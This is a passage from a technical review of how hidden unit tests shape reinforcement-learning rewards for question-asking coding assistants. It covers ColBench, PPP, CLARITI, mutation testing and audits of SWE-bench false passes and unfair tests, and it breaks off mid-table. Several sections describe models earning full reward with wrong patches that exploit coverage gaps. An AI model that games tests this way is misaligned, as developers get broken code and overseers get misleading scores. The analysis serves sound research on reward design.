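| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51 |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90 |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93 |

Without the effort reward, the assistant asked more and more medium- and high-effort questions as training went on. With the reward, medium-effort questions became more common at first and then rarer, while the total number of questions rose from 0.5 to 1.2 per conversation. The model seems to have learned to ask questions first and to avoid medium-effort ones later.

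The lack of a penalty for asking questions explains why training didn't discourage bad ones, but not why they increased. A question that only gets "I don't know" has no value, so the task reward should neither encourage nor discourage it. The most likely reason for the increase is that GRPO also reinforces the useless questions in a successful rollout.

Questions that take the user more effort may also save the assistant work. If the user is willing to look through the code, the assistant can find the right function by asking, which doesn't use up its limited output as searching does. In ColBench, the assistant has no searching to hand over, because its alternative to asking is guessing.

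The preference reward may add to the problem. The version whose questions got steadily worse still had that reward, and one of the reward's preferences penalises the assistant for asking fewer than three questions. Other preferences penalise asking questions, so the net effect is unclear, but proactivity was lower with the task and preference rewards (37.75) than with the task reward alone (42.45). The worsening questions may therefore not show the effect of training on results alone.

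The researchers also argue that asking many poor questions can hurt performance on the task itself. The ablation shows no such harm on function location, where the version trained only on the task reward did best. On a set of web-search questions, adding the other two rewards raised accuracy from 25.45% to 26.63%. The effort reward changed the assistant's questions far more than its task performance.

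The researchers used hidden tests only after training, when they gave the trained assistant 100 complete SWE-bench problems and it had to write the fix itself. On vague requests, its success rate rose from 0.29 to about 0.36, and it asked 1.8 questions per problem instead of 0.1. On the original, precise requests, success fell from 0.558 to about 0.530. The gain of about seven problems on vague requests is encouraging, but chance could explain both that gain and the drop on precise requests.

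These results don't contradict Kong and colleagues' comparison, in which conversations got shorter. Their small model gained little from the answers and probably lost reward with every turn. In the PPP experiments, a larger model earned partial credit for each function it located and could ask the user questions without penalty. Neither study shows how hidden tests affect the number of questions when asking carries no penalty and training runs long enough to change whether the model asks.

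### Rewarding the questions directly

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) train CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that only asks questions, without using any test results in the reward. CLARITI reads a vague issue and writes a single batch of questions. A simulated user answers them using the full issue, and a separate coding agent then writes the fix.

They considered using the agent's success as the reward but rejected it for two reasons. Every batch of questions would need a full run of the coding agent, with up to 30 steps of thousands of tokens each. And the result wouldn't show why a batch had helped or failed. Instead, a language model judges each batch in four stages:

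- non-redundancy, the share of questions that the vague issue doesn't already answer;
- diversity, the share that don't resemble each other or the questions asked about other issues;
- answerability, the share that the full issue answers;
- task relevance, a score for how useful the requested kind of information tends to be.

The reward is the average of the four:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(r_{\text{non-redundancy}} + r_{\text{diversity}} + r_{\text{answerability}} + r_{\text{relevance}})$$

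A batch that fails an early stage gets zero and doesn't reach the later ones. This order prevents the model from earning reward for questions the vague issue already answers. For example, if the vague issue mentions that the build fails with exit code 1, the question "What exit code does the build return?" is still answerable from the full issue, so it could earn reward without the first stage.

Test results influence the reward only through the weights in the last stage. To set these weights, Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed different kinds of information from issues and ran the coding agent on 700 of the resulting versions. They used Shapley values, a method for dividing credit among contributing factors, to estimate how strongly each kind of information was associated with passing the tests. Error messages and other descriptions of the failure got the largest weight, 0.340, followed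 by implementation details with 0.184. Links to external sources got the smallest, 0.065. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the exact order isn't reliable.

The four stages roughly separate the things that make a question valuable. The answer must be new, the user must be able to give it, and it must change the outcome. A question that fails any of these conditions has no value, so their scores should be multiplied, but CLARITI's reward adds them. An unanswerable request for a stack trace therefore still earns credit for being new, distinctive and relevant. Hidden tests would give that request no reward, but measuring the difference would take many compute-intensive runs.

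The next table compares the same coding agent's results on 250 vague issues when the questions came from different sources. "Answerable" is the share of questions that could be answered from the full issue.

| Source of the questions | Issues solved (%) | Questions per issue | Answerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4 | 0 | none |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6 | 5.2 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 | 36.9 |
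| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 | 37.3 |
| Full issue, no questions needed | 41.6 | 0 | none |

CLARITI's questions recovered about three quarters of the performance the agent lost to vague issue descriptions. It succeeded on only three more of the 250 issues than GPT-5, so the two are level on success, but CLARITI needed two fewer questions per issue. It asked about error information in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. In one issue about unwanted spaces in PDF output, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect results. GPT-5 asked whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting system's internal spacing, which few people reporting such a bug would know.

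Part of the restraint may come from averaging the reward scores over a batch, because a question that is worse than the others then lowers the total even if its answer would help a little. For one issue in the plotting library Matplotlib, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and CLARITI asked none. Vijayvargiya and colleagues see CLARITI's silence as a by-product of the staged reward rather than a deliberate policy. But averaging doesn't fully explain the behavior, because reinforcement learning also doubled the number of questions per issue, from 1.5 to 3.0.

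To see which stages matter, they removed the last two in turn.

| Training | Issues solved (%) | Questions per issue | Answerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 24.2 | 1.5 | 38.2 |
| Without answerability | 24.4 | 2.5 | 34.1 |
| Without task relevance | 32.0 | 2.2 | 39.0 |
| All four stages | 36.8 | 3.0 | 37.3 |

Without the answerability stage, the questions were almost useless. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent by cluttering its context. The other results don't fit this explanation well. GPT-5 Nano's questions were no more answerable and twice as numerous, yet the agent solved 29.6% of the issues with their help. The versions without answerability and without task relevance both got answers to roughly 0.85 questions per issue, but the agent solved far more issues with the second. Something else about the questions must have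 mattered, perhaps which of them got answers.

Even with all four stages, the full issue could answer only about three in eight of CLARITI's questions. In the PPP runs with penalties and bonus, more than nine in ten questions were good. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the two studies used different judges. PPP's assistant also has the advantage of being able to explore the code before it asks, whereas CLARITI has only the vague issue.

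### Habits that need a reward of their own

Hidden tests can teach an assistant to ask about whatever decides whether its code passes. The clearest evidence is the model that asked for the missing task instead of asking about the empty list, even though the question itself earned no reward. Tests can also teach an assistant to ask more questions when more information is missing. To learn either habit, the assistant must ask the right question in some early rollouts and be able to use the answer, so a weak model may need a warm-up or a temporary reward for informative answers.

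A reward based only on unit tests doesn't discourage unnecessary questions. Asking something that the developer can't answer, or that the assistant could settle by reading the code, doesn't lower the score of a correct program. If the developer reads the code to answer, the question may even raise the score. Training the assistant to respect the developer's time therefore requires a separate reward or a budget, as does training it to follow preferences about the form of questions. When the PPP researchers left out the preference reward, compliance with one user's request for questions in JSON, a structured data format that doesn't affect test results, fell from nearly 100% to about 30%.

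A flat penalty per question is a blunt way to provide this. In `late_fee`, it could stop the assistant from asking about the cap as well as about whole numbers. In GRPO, even a very small penalty alone determines which attempts are favored whenever the test results in a group are equal. PPP's penalties are better targeted because they apply to questions the developer can't easily answer and not to the useful ones. PPP also sets a minimum of zero on each rollout's reward, so the penalties can't favor one attempt over another when all of them have failed the task. A budget like Rajput and Vogelstein's imposes no penalty until the assistant exceeds it, but someone has to decide how many questions a task deserves.

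A reward for answerable questions could make the assistant ask about negative balances if the developer's description mentions the rule, but neither penalties nor a budget would.

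## Requirements that no test checks

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Two tests are enough to bring the reference program for `late_fee` to 100%:

```python
self.assertEqual(late_fee(2, 200), 0)
self.assertEqual(late_fee(10, 200), 20)
```

The first call ends at `return 0`, and the second runs the line with the formula. The `if` condition is true in one call and false in the other, so branch coverage, which counts the outcomes of each decision, is also complete. But code with no cap passes both tests, and so does code that returns a negative fee for a negative balance. Coverage doesn't reveal either gap because the cap is part of a line that already runs, and the rule for negative balances (requirement C) is on the same line as the grace period.

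A test can also run the right case without checking that the result is correct. If it calls `late_fee(10, -200)` and asserts only that the answer is a number, it runs the code for requirement C, but a fee of −20 still passes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an unchecked requirement in Django. The code had to give the database password to another program, which accepts only strings. The project's test used a password that was already a string, so 25 patches from coding agents passed even though they left out the conversion.

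Tests check a requirement only if at least one of them fails when the code violates it. Mutation testing measures this directly. It puts small deliberate errors into the reference program, one at a time, and runs the tests on each faulty copy, or mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Here are four mutants of `late_fee` and the verdict of the ten hidden tests:

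| Change to the reference program | Does a hidden test fail? |
|---|---|
| `<= 3` becomes `< 3` | Yes |
| The cap of 50 becomes 60 | Yes |
| `min` becomes `max` | Yes |
| `or balance < 0` disappears | No |

The mutation score is 75%, and the surviving mutant shows that no test checks requirement C. Some mutants survive because they don't change the program's behavior, and these shouldn't count. For example, changing `balance < 0` to `balance <= 0` has no effect because the fee on a balance of zero is zero either way. *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024) uses a related measure, the share of faulty programs that fail the tests, because line coverage alone is a poor measure of test strength.

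### Requirement C and the reward

No hidden test covers requirement C, so when questions carry no penalty, asking about negative balances does not affect the reward. How often the assistant asks about them then depends on its habits from before training and on what else it asks in the same conversations, because GRPO reinforces everything in a successful rollout.

With any penalty on questions, asking about C lowers the reward instead of leaving it unchanged. Suppose all five rollouts in a group ask about the grace period and the cap and pass every test, and one of them also asks about negative balances. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, four rollouts get 0.98 and the more careful one gets 0.97. Its advantage is −2 and the others get +0.5, however small the penalty. As the assistant masters the tested requirements, groups like this become more common and the pressure against asking about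 C grows.

If no test checks a rule, an assistant loses no reward by failing to ask about it, or by knowing the rule and leaving it out of the code. The information score that Kong and colleagues use would give some credit for asking about the rule, but not for coding it correctly.

Return values can't show some of what developers want. `late_fee` passes the same tests with its variables renamed `x1` and `x2`. A function that looks up customers by pasting their names into a database query can pass every test with ordinary names and still let an attacker run commands through the name field. A test can try one such attack, but a secure function must also withstand attacks that nobody thought to test. Maintainable code must be easy to change in ways that nobody has requested yet. The assistant therefore gets no reward for asking who will call the function or who will maintain it.

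Masud and colleagues recommend adding learned judgments of secondary qualities such as style only once the code works, so that good style can't make up for wrong results. Besides tests, *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes using a scoring rubric as the reward for web interfaces and the user's reactions as the reward for real-world agent tasks.

### How often wrong code passes

ColBench's filter confirms that a task's function and tests agree, but not that the tests cover what the developer wants. For example, ten copies of the test call `late_fee(10, 200)` would pass the filter.

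Collections built from GitHub issues use a somewhat stronger check, in which the tests must fail on the original code and pass with the reference fix. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, point out that this shows only that the reward is attainable. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, found that their best test generator produced tests that met this check on 59.29% of 619 tasks, but the tests also accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones on only 9.21% of the tasks.

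Better tests can expose wrong programs that passed the original ones. According to Yu and colleagues, the 2023 project EvalPlus extended HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, with 80 times as many tests. In the evaluation of ClarifyGPT, GPT-4 wrote programs without asking questions, and at least 27% of those that passed the original tests must have failed the extended ones.

The false-pass rate also depends on which model writes the code. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared the tests in TACO, a collection of contest problems, with verdicts from official tests and contest sites. About 12% of GPT-4o's passing programs were wrong, compared with 39% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, whose rate rose to 82% on the hardest problems. A weak model submits more wrong programs, so more of them pass. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which often starts from a model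 that usually fails.

Audits of SWE-bench have found false passes among the strongest coding agents too. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for half of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In *Probe to Generate* (2026), a different set of added tests lowered the scores of ten agents by 4.2 to 9.0%. Those tests rejected mostly different patches from those caught by UTBoost, an earlier method, so each audit probably misses many false passes.

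Two audits from late 2026 examined training data. In one, Zhang and colleagues sampled eight attempts per task from a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 SWE-Gym tasks and examined the 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests. They counted a patch as a false pass only if two language models judged it wrong and a script confirmed the error by giving the same output on the original code and the reference fix but a different output on the patch. By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were false passes, and another 37.3% were undetermined. The false-pass rate was between 19% and 36% at every level of difficulty, so choosing harder tasks would not avoid the problem.

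The script can only reveal damage to something that worked before, so the audit misses incomplete fixes. On the other hand, when two of the researchers examined 15 of the false passes by hand, one judged only 10 to be wrong and the other 12. If those proportions held for all the false passes, 17 to 21% of passing patches would be wrong in this way.

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 17,861 tasks that had passed the standard check. They had an agent write plausible but wrong patches and score them with the program that computes the training reward. On 5,351 tasks, or 30%, a wrong patch earned full reward. This is the share of tasks on which a false pass is possible, and it doesn't measure how often a model in training would produce one.

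All these audits examine coding problems that come with a written description, and none covers ColBench. ColBench's tests could be better than the audited ones because its functions are short, or worse because the same model wrote both the functions and their tests.

### Training on weak and strong tests

A false pass matters for training only if it changes what the model learns. Four experiments trained the same model with weaker and stronger tests and compared the results on held-out problems. Scores are the percentage of attempts that solved a problem.

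| Experiment | Model | Held-out problems | Weaker tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 105 from LiveCodeBench | 36.95 | 39.42 |
| *CodeContests+* | Qwen2.5-32B | LiveCodeBench, medium difficulty | 78.6 | 81.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | SWE-bench Verified | 55.5 | 59.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.6 | 62.6 |

He and colleagues used about 5,000 contest problems and a full-pass reward. The model ended up slightly below its untrained score of 38.48 with the weaker tests and slightly above it with the stronger ones. The difference was larger when the model had ten attempts per problem (57.1% against 64.8%), though a difference of that size is only eight problems out of 105. Wang, Liu and colleagues (*CodeContests+*, 2025) found gains at every difficulty level, but only about one point on easy and hard problems.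 *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on contest problems with 16 tests each, taken from either the old or the new set. The new tests brought more sustained gains on medium and hard problems.

The contest experiments don't isolate the effect of coverage, because the better tests also reject fewer correct programs. In the original CodeContests data, more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems had tests that rejected at least nine out of ten correct submissions. Fixing those tests could explain the whole improvement.

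Liu and colleagues came closer to a clean comparison. They strengthened the tests for tasks on which a wrong patch had earned full reward. The reference fix still had to pass, and every new check had to follow from the issue or from established public behaviour. They managed this for 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on 4,889 of those tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. The model trained with the stronger tests was ahead at every step they compared. It solved 59.1% of the held-out problems after 200 steps, while the other model never got above 55.5% in 350 steps.

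This is the best evidence that coverage gaps harm training, but it comes from one run of each kind. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their runs with three random seeds, the scores on SWE-bench Verified had standard deviations of one to two points. A lead of 3.6 points is only slightly larger than one would usually expect from luck alone.

Zhang and colleagues found no such lead. They turned the scripts that had exposed false passes into 493 new tests for 143 of their 512 training tasks. Training with these tests changed the average score over the three seeds by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set. The model had barely adapted to the new tests. In the two runs they could check, it passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than a model trained without them.

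Both results can be right, because the second intervention was much weaker. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for every task in their comparison, whereas the new tests in the SWE-Gym experiment covered 28% of the tasks and caught about a quarter of the false passes. Its training lasted 80 steps of 16 tasks each, so strengthened tasks came up only about 360 times. The held-out tests also have gaps, so a model could have learned to write fewer wrong patches without getting a better score.

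Both experiments show that training reward is a poor guide to the quality of tests. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, choosing tests by the training curves alone would have favored the weak ones. By step 250, the model trained with weak tests had solved 40.9% of its tasks in all eight attempts, compared with 29.0% for the model that did better on held-out problems.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports arithmetic experiments that show one way false passes could hold back learning. When rewards were flipped at random, models learned more slowly but reached a similar level in the end. When wrong answers close to the right one were consistently rewarded, progress stopped early. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to earn the reward, so the groups of answers no longer contained differences in reward to learn from.

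A coverage gap produces consistent errors. Code that meets every requirement except C passes all ten tests every time. An assistant can therefore learn to handle the grace period and the cap, then stop improving because its program earns full reward even though it is still wrong.

### Better tests

**Adding tests.** He et al. use a language model to generate test inputs for contest problems. The model first writes ten small inputs itself. It then writes programs that produce random inputs within the allowed ranges, or inputs for each type of answer. Finally, it imagines flawed solutions and writes programs that generate inputs to break them. Correct programs written by people supply the expected outputs, and an input is kept only if two of these programs agree on its output. The process costs about $0.23 per problem.

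When the tests used only the ten inputs that the model wrote directly, 42% of the passing programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were correct. Adding the random and type-based inputs raised this to 65%, and adding the inputs aimed at flawed solutions raised it to 79%. The 42% figure is worrying for ColBench, where a language model also wrote the tests directly. But many wrong contest programs are wrong only because they are too slow, and speed matters little for a short business function.

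Adding tests to ColBench would be easy because the reference program can compute the expected result for any input. A generator that draws balances between −1,000 and 1,000 would produce a negative balance about half the time, and the reference program would return the correct fee of zero. These tests would check requirement C even if nobody had noticed that it was untested. They would also dominate a pass-rate reward, so they would need weighting.

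The kind of tests matters more than their number. The smallest version of CodeContests+ has about 25 tests per problem, a quarter of the original number, yet it yields over 80% more problems with reliable verdicts. New tests can also reject correct solutions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), added tests reduced false passes on one problem from 20.28% to 3.00%, but about a fifth of the correct solutions then failed.

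Yu and colleagues use mutation testing to decide which tests to write. They first generate tests for relevant lines that no existing test runs. A language model then produces mutants, which are altered versions of the reference fix that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves the same as the reference fix. If a mutant behaves differently but passes all the tests, the system writes a new test to reject it. If a mutant behaves the same but fails a test, the system loosens that test.

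In `late_fee`, the mutant without `or balance < 0` would pass all ten tests. The models would presumably vote that it behaves differently, and the system would add a test such as `late_fee(10, -200) == 0`. This takes more work than trying random inputs, but it finds gaps that random inputs would rarely reveal, such as an untested special rule for one customer.

Both approaches depend on the reference program. This isn't a limitation in ColBench, where the program defines what the simulated developer wants. In a real project, the reference fix may omit something the developer wanted, and no mutant of the fix will reveal the omission.

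**Tests generated from a specification.** *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting with the requirements instead of a program. A coding agent has to build a web server that stores and returns data, then modify it over 100 rounds of requests. The specification is a structured list of data types, fields, relationships and rules. Each round, the system changes five things in the list and describes the changes to the agent in natural language. Ordinary code, not a language model, then generates tests from the updated list, including checks that the server reads and writes each field and rejects invalid values.

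The tests reveal failures to meet requirements like C. Agents often write code that accepts an empty value for a field that the instructions say must not be empty. The best combination of model and agent software lasted 6.2 rounds on average before its first failure. With detailed test feedback and two retries per round, the best average was 57.0 rounds. Since the agent has to keep changing its own code, the later tests may also penalize code that is hard to maintain, though Sobal and colleagues didn't measure this separately.

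The tests need no language model, but the conversations are expensive. One model used 4.5 billion input tokens for 20 scenarios, and Sobal and colleagues estimate that the same run would cost $13,600 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. *StaminaBench* has only been used for evaluation, and its instructions hide nothing from the agent.

The same design would suit training with a simulated developer. A generator could store the grace period, the cap and the treatment of negative balances as separate entries, leave some of them out of the opening request, and write at least one test for every entry. This would ensure that every listed requirement has a test, but it would limit the tasks to programs that such a list can describe.

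**A tester that learns alongside the coder.** Fixed tests become less useful as the coder learns to avoid the errors they catch. CURE, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each task, the model writes 16 of each, and every program runs against every test. The training data also include some trusted tests, and a program counts as correct if it passes all of those. Suppose $W$ programs are wrong, and $w$ of them pass a generated test $u$. The test then earns

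$$R_u = \begin{cases} W - w & \text{if every correct program passes } u \\ -w & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A test therefore earns the most by rejecting many wrong programs without rejecting a correct one. A test that everything passes earns nothing.

Averaged over five benchmarks and two model sizes, CURE raised the accuracy of the generated tests by 37.8 points and the accuracy of the code by 5.3 points. Wang and colleagues then used a tester trained with CURE as the only source of reward for another model, which improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. However, a wrong program still passed a correct generated test 36.5% of the time, so the method relies on many tests.

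CURE needs no reference program, but it can't make up for a requirement that the trusted tests miss. Suppose the trusted tests are the ten for `late_fee`. Of 16 programs, 12 pass them all, but some of those 12 violate requirement C by returning −20 for an overpaid account. The other four lack the cap, though one of them handles negative balances correctly. A generated test for the cap earns 4. A correct test for requirement C earns −1, because it rejects programs that count as correct and accepts one that counts as wrong. Training would therefore teach the tester to avoid writing tests for requirement C, which the trusted tests don't check.

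### Whether tested requirements help with untested ones

A missing test in one task may do little harm if other tasks test a similar requirement. An assistant trains on thousands of functions, and many of them have a special rule for negative numbers. It can't see which rules have tests, so it may learn to ask about negative numbers in general, including in `late_fee`.

How well this works depends on how often other tasks test the rule. Suppose one in ten functions with a rule for negative numbers has a hidden test for it, and that test is one of ten. With a pass-rate reward, asking the developer about the rule adds 0.1 to the reward in those tasks and nothing in the rest, or 0.01 on average. If questions carry no penalty, the assistant has a small reason to ask every time. A penalty of 0.02 per question gives it a reason never to ask, even though the answer always matters to the developer.

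Training on weak tests still improves models. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, every task had tests that accepted a wrong patch, yet training on them raised the model's score on new problems from 47.4% to as much as 55.5%. The model learned from the behaviour that the tests did check, and what it learned was useful on other problems.

The SWE-Gym experiment gives more direct evidence about untested behaviour. Zhang and colleagues ran the new tests on patches from the model that never trained with those tests. On the strengthened tasks, about 19% of the patches that passed the original tests failed the new ones, and this share stayed about the same throughout training. As the model learned to pass the original tests, its passing patches became neither more nor less likely to fail on behaviour those tests left out.

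Those tests mostly concerned existing behaviour, which a coding agent can discover by reading the code. An assistant might also guess that a customer who has overpaid shouldn't be charged a late fee. It can't guess a cap of 50, so if no test checked the cap, the program would be correct only if the assistant was in the habit of asking about it. The questions an assistant learns to ask seem to depend closely on the tests. In Rajput and Vogelstein's example with the damaged description, the assistant's question before training affected hardly any of the tests, and after training it asked one that decided the result of nearly all of them.

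## Tests that demand what the developer never says

Suppose someone adds a rule for impossible input to the reference program for `late_fee`, along with an eleventh hidden test:

```python
def test_negative_days(self):
    with self.assertRaises(ValueError) as caught:
        late_fee(-1, 200)
    self.assertEqual(str(caught.exception),
                     "days_late cannot be negative")
```

The function now has to stop with an error when the number of late days is negative, and the error message has to match word for word. The simulated developer in this example has only the text of the issue, which mentions the grace period and the cap but not negative days, so it can't answer if the assistant asks about them. A program that raises the error "days_late must be at least 0" would satisfy any reasonable developer, but it fails the test because the wording is different. Code that meets the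 stated requirements but fails the tests is called a false fail.

Let $m$ be 1 if the program produces this exact message and 0 otherwise. As before, $a$ and $b$ record whether the assistant knows about the grace period and the cap. The two rewards become

$$R_{\text{rate}} = \frac{6 + 3a + b + m}{11} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{full}} = a\,b\,m$$

Under full-pass reward, every conversation now gets zero unless the assistant guesses the wording, however good its questions are. Under pass-rate reward, an assistant that knows both rules but doesn't guess the wording fails only the eleventh test and gets 10/11, or about 0.91. If no rollout in the group guesses the wording, adding that test multiplies every pass-rate reward by 10/11, which leaves the advantages unchanged because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

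That protection disappears as soon as one rollout guesses correctly. Suppose all five rollouts ask about both rules and code them correctly, and one also happens to use the right message. It gets a reward of 1 and the others get 10/11, which gives advantages of +2 and −0.5, the same as under full-pass reward. Training then makes that message more probable, along with everything else the assistant wrote in that conversation. Once the assistant reliably passes the other ten tests, only the eleventh still affects training on this task.

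### Four reasons for a false fail

A good program can fail a hidden test for four different reasons, which need different repairs.

| Reason | Example in `late_fee` | What the assistant learns by asking |
|---|---|---|
| The developer doesn't know the detail | Negative days must raise an error | "I don't know" |
| The developer knows it but never reveals it | Fees stop at 50, but the developer skips that question in a long list | Nothing |
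| The developer would accept several solutions | The error must have one exact wording | "Any clear message is fine" |
| The test is wrong | A fee of 6 on the third day | "No fee up to three days late" |

These reasons can overlap. In the eleventh test, the developer doesn't know that negative days need an error, and would also accept any clear message. An unrevealed requirement, like those Raghavendra and colleagues found, is a fault in the simulated developer. The other three faults are in the task.

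ColBench partly protects against this by letting its simulated developer read the reference program and by discarding any task whose program fails the task's tests. If `late_fee` were a ColBench task, the developer could therefore see the exact error message. But the developer answers in plain language without quoting code, so it might say only that negative days cause an error. The assistant would then have to ask for the exact wording, and the developer would have to give it.

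### Unfair tests in SWE-bench and its successors

Tests from real projects are more prone to this problem because programmers wrote them to check one particular fix, often after a discussion that isn't in the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example very similar to the eleventh test. Someone reports that a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignores its `copy` argument, and asks whether they have missed something. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning for the argument with exact wording, including two version numbers. The project's programmers settled on that wording in a discussion of the fix that the assistant never sees.

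To find such problems, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions, and the most severe rating counted. A 2 or 3 on either scale disqualified the problem. By this standard, 38.3% of the issues were too underspecified and 61.1% of the problems had unfair tests. These and other faults ruled out 68.3% of the problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining ones.

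Using the most severe of three ratings inflates these shares, and OpenAI acknowledges that the filter was probably too strict. If the three reviewers had flagged tests independently, each would have needed to flag only about 27% of the problems to produce the 61.1%. Removing the flagged problems still raised GPT-4o's best score from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one, and scores also improved among problems of similar estimated difficulty.

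Many unfair tests got through anyway. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. Tests enforced particular implementation details in 35.5% and checked functions that the issue hadn't asked for in 18.8%. OpenAI chose these problems because o3 often failed them, so the rate doesn't apply to the full set of 500. Still, about 82 of the 500 were faulty, even though three reviewers had cleared each one.

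One of them comes from the code checker pylint. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which appears nowhere in the issue. If a solution doesn't define a function with that name, the test file crashes before any of its tests run. Every test in the file then fails, so a pass-rate reward helps little. In a SymPy problem, the original fix resolved three issues and the tests cover all three, but the assistant sees only one of them.

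**SWE-Bench Pro.** OpenAI recommended this harder set as a replacement because it found fewer signs that models had seen the solutions during training. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Coding agents with a final human review judged 200 of them broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. These totals include tests that accept incomplete solutions, so the share of tasks that reject correct solutions is smaller. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports one task whose description asks for a single space where the hidden test expects two, so an assistant that follows the description exactly will fail.

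*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks. In 141 tasks, the main fault was an unstated requirement, and in another 15 it was a contradiction between the instructions and the tests. Together, these make up 21% of the original set. Over half of the 480 instead had faults in the grading software or its environment.

In one of these tasks, the assistant has to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions were to give names exactly as the system returned them, with only surrounding spaces removed. When the system returned no readable name, two agents used the folder name, `Sample.app`, but the test's expected output was `Sample`. None of the agents solved the original version. After Dan and colleagues added a sentence about removing the `.app` ending, all five systems they tested solved it.

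### Unfair tests during training

An unfair test gives a model a lower score than it deserves in a benchmark, and in training it can also change the model. Zhang and colleagues, whose audit of wrong patches that pass appears in the previous section, also checked SWE-Gym for tests that reject correct patches. Two language models from different companies checked each assertion in the tests. If either model flagged an assertion as possibly unfair, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed in the detail in question, and ran the tests on it.

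Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. About half of these cases involved behaviour the issue didn't ask for. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth. Requiring a detail that an assistant could work out from the codebase, such as a naming convention, didn't count as an error. The 55% may be somewhat high. Two of the researchers checked 45 suspicious assertions by hand and agreed that the required detail was missing from both the issue and the codebase in only 33 of them.

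SWE-Gym's agents had no developer to ask, but even a simulated developer with only the issue text couldn't have supplied the details that the tests require and the issue omits. If most of the issue were hidden from the agent and the tests stayed the same, the agent could ask the developer about the hidden text, but the developer still couldn't supply those missing details.

Zhang and colleagues then traced the faulty tasks through training with GRPO and a full-pass reward. Among tasks the untrained model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had unfair tests, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The faulty tasks it never solved did little direct harm, because their rollouts nearly always got zero reward. The faulty tasks it sometimes solved made up 19.5% of all groups with a training signal.

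One of these tasks came from the data library pandas. The issue called for deprecating a certain kind of input but didn't specify the warning's wording, and the hidden test required the original text. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the original sentence passed, while four others failed only because of their wording. GRPO therefore reinforced that sentence, even though most of the group had made the requested change.

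A common way to clean training data is to drop tasks a model never solves. In this experiment, this filter would have removed 40% of the faulty tasks but only 4% of the groups in which they affected training. Zhang and colleagues compared the filter with their own audit by training Qwen3.5-9B on 512 tasks chosen in different ways. The scores are percentages of held-out problems solved, averaged over three runs.

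| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 |

Training on the audited tasks gave the best results on both benchmarks, beating the original tasks by 2.4 and 2.7 points. The runs' results overlap on each benchmark, but averaged over both, every run on audited tasks improved more than every run on original tasks. The gain may come from removing bad training signals, or from replacing impossible tasks with hard ones the model could learn from. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

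### When a model sees a wrong test result

Hidden tests influence the assistant only through the reward. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model sees a wrong test result and can revise its program. Its method, COBALT, trains a model on recorded attempts at programming problems. The model sees the earlier programs and test results, then writes the next program.

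The experiment with incorrect results used 184 contest problems. In each, the expected outputs of two visible tests were swapped, so no correct program could pass either test. The other visible tests and the hidden tests used for the score remained correct. The model saw one failing test before each revision. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed all the hidden tests.

| Model | First program | After one revision | After eight revisions |
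|---|---|---|---|
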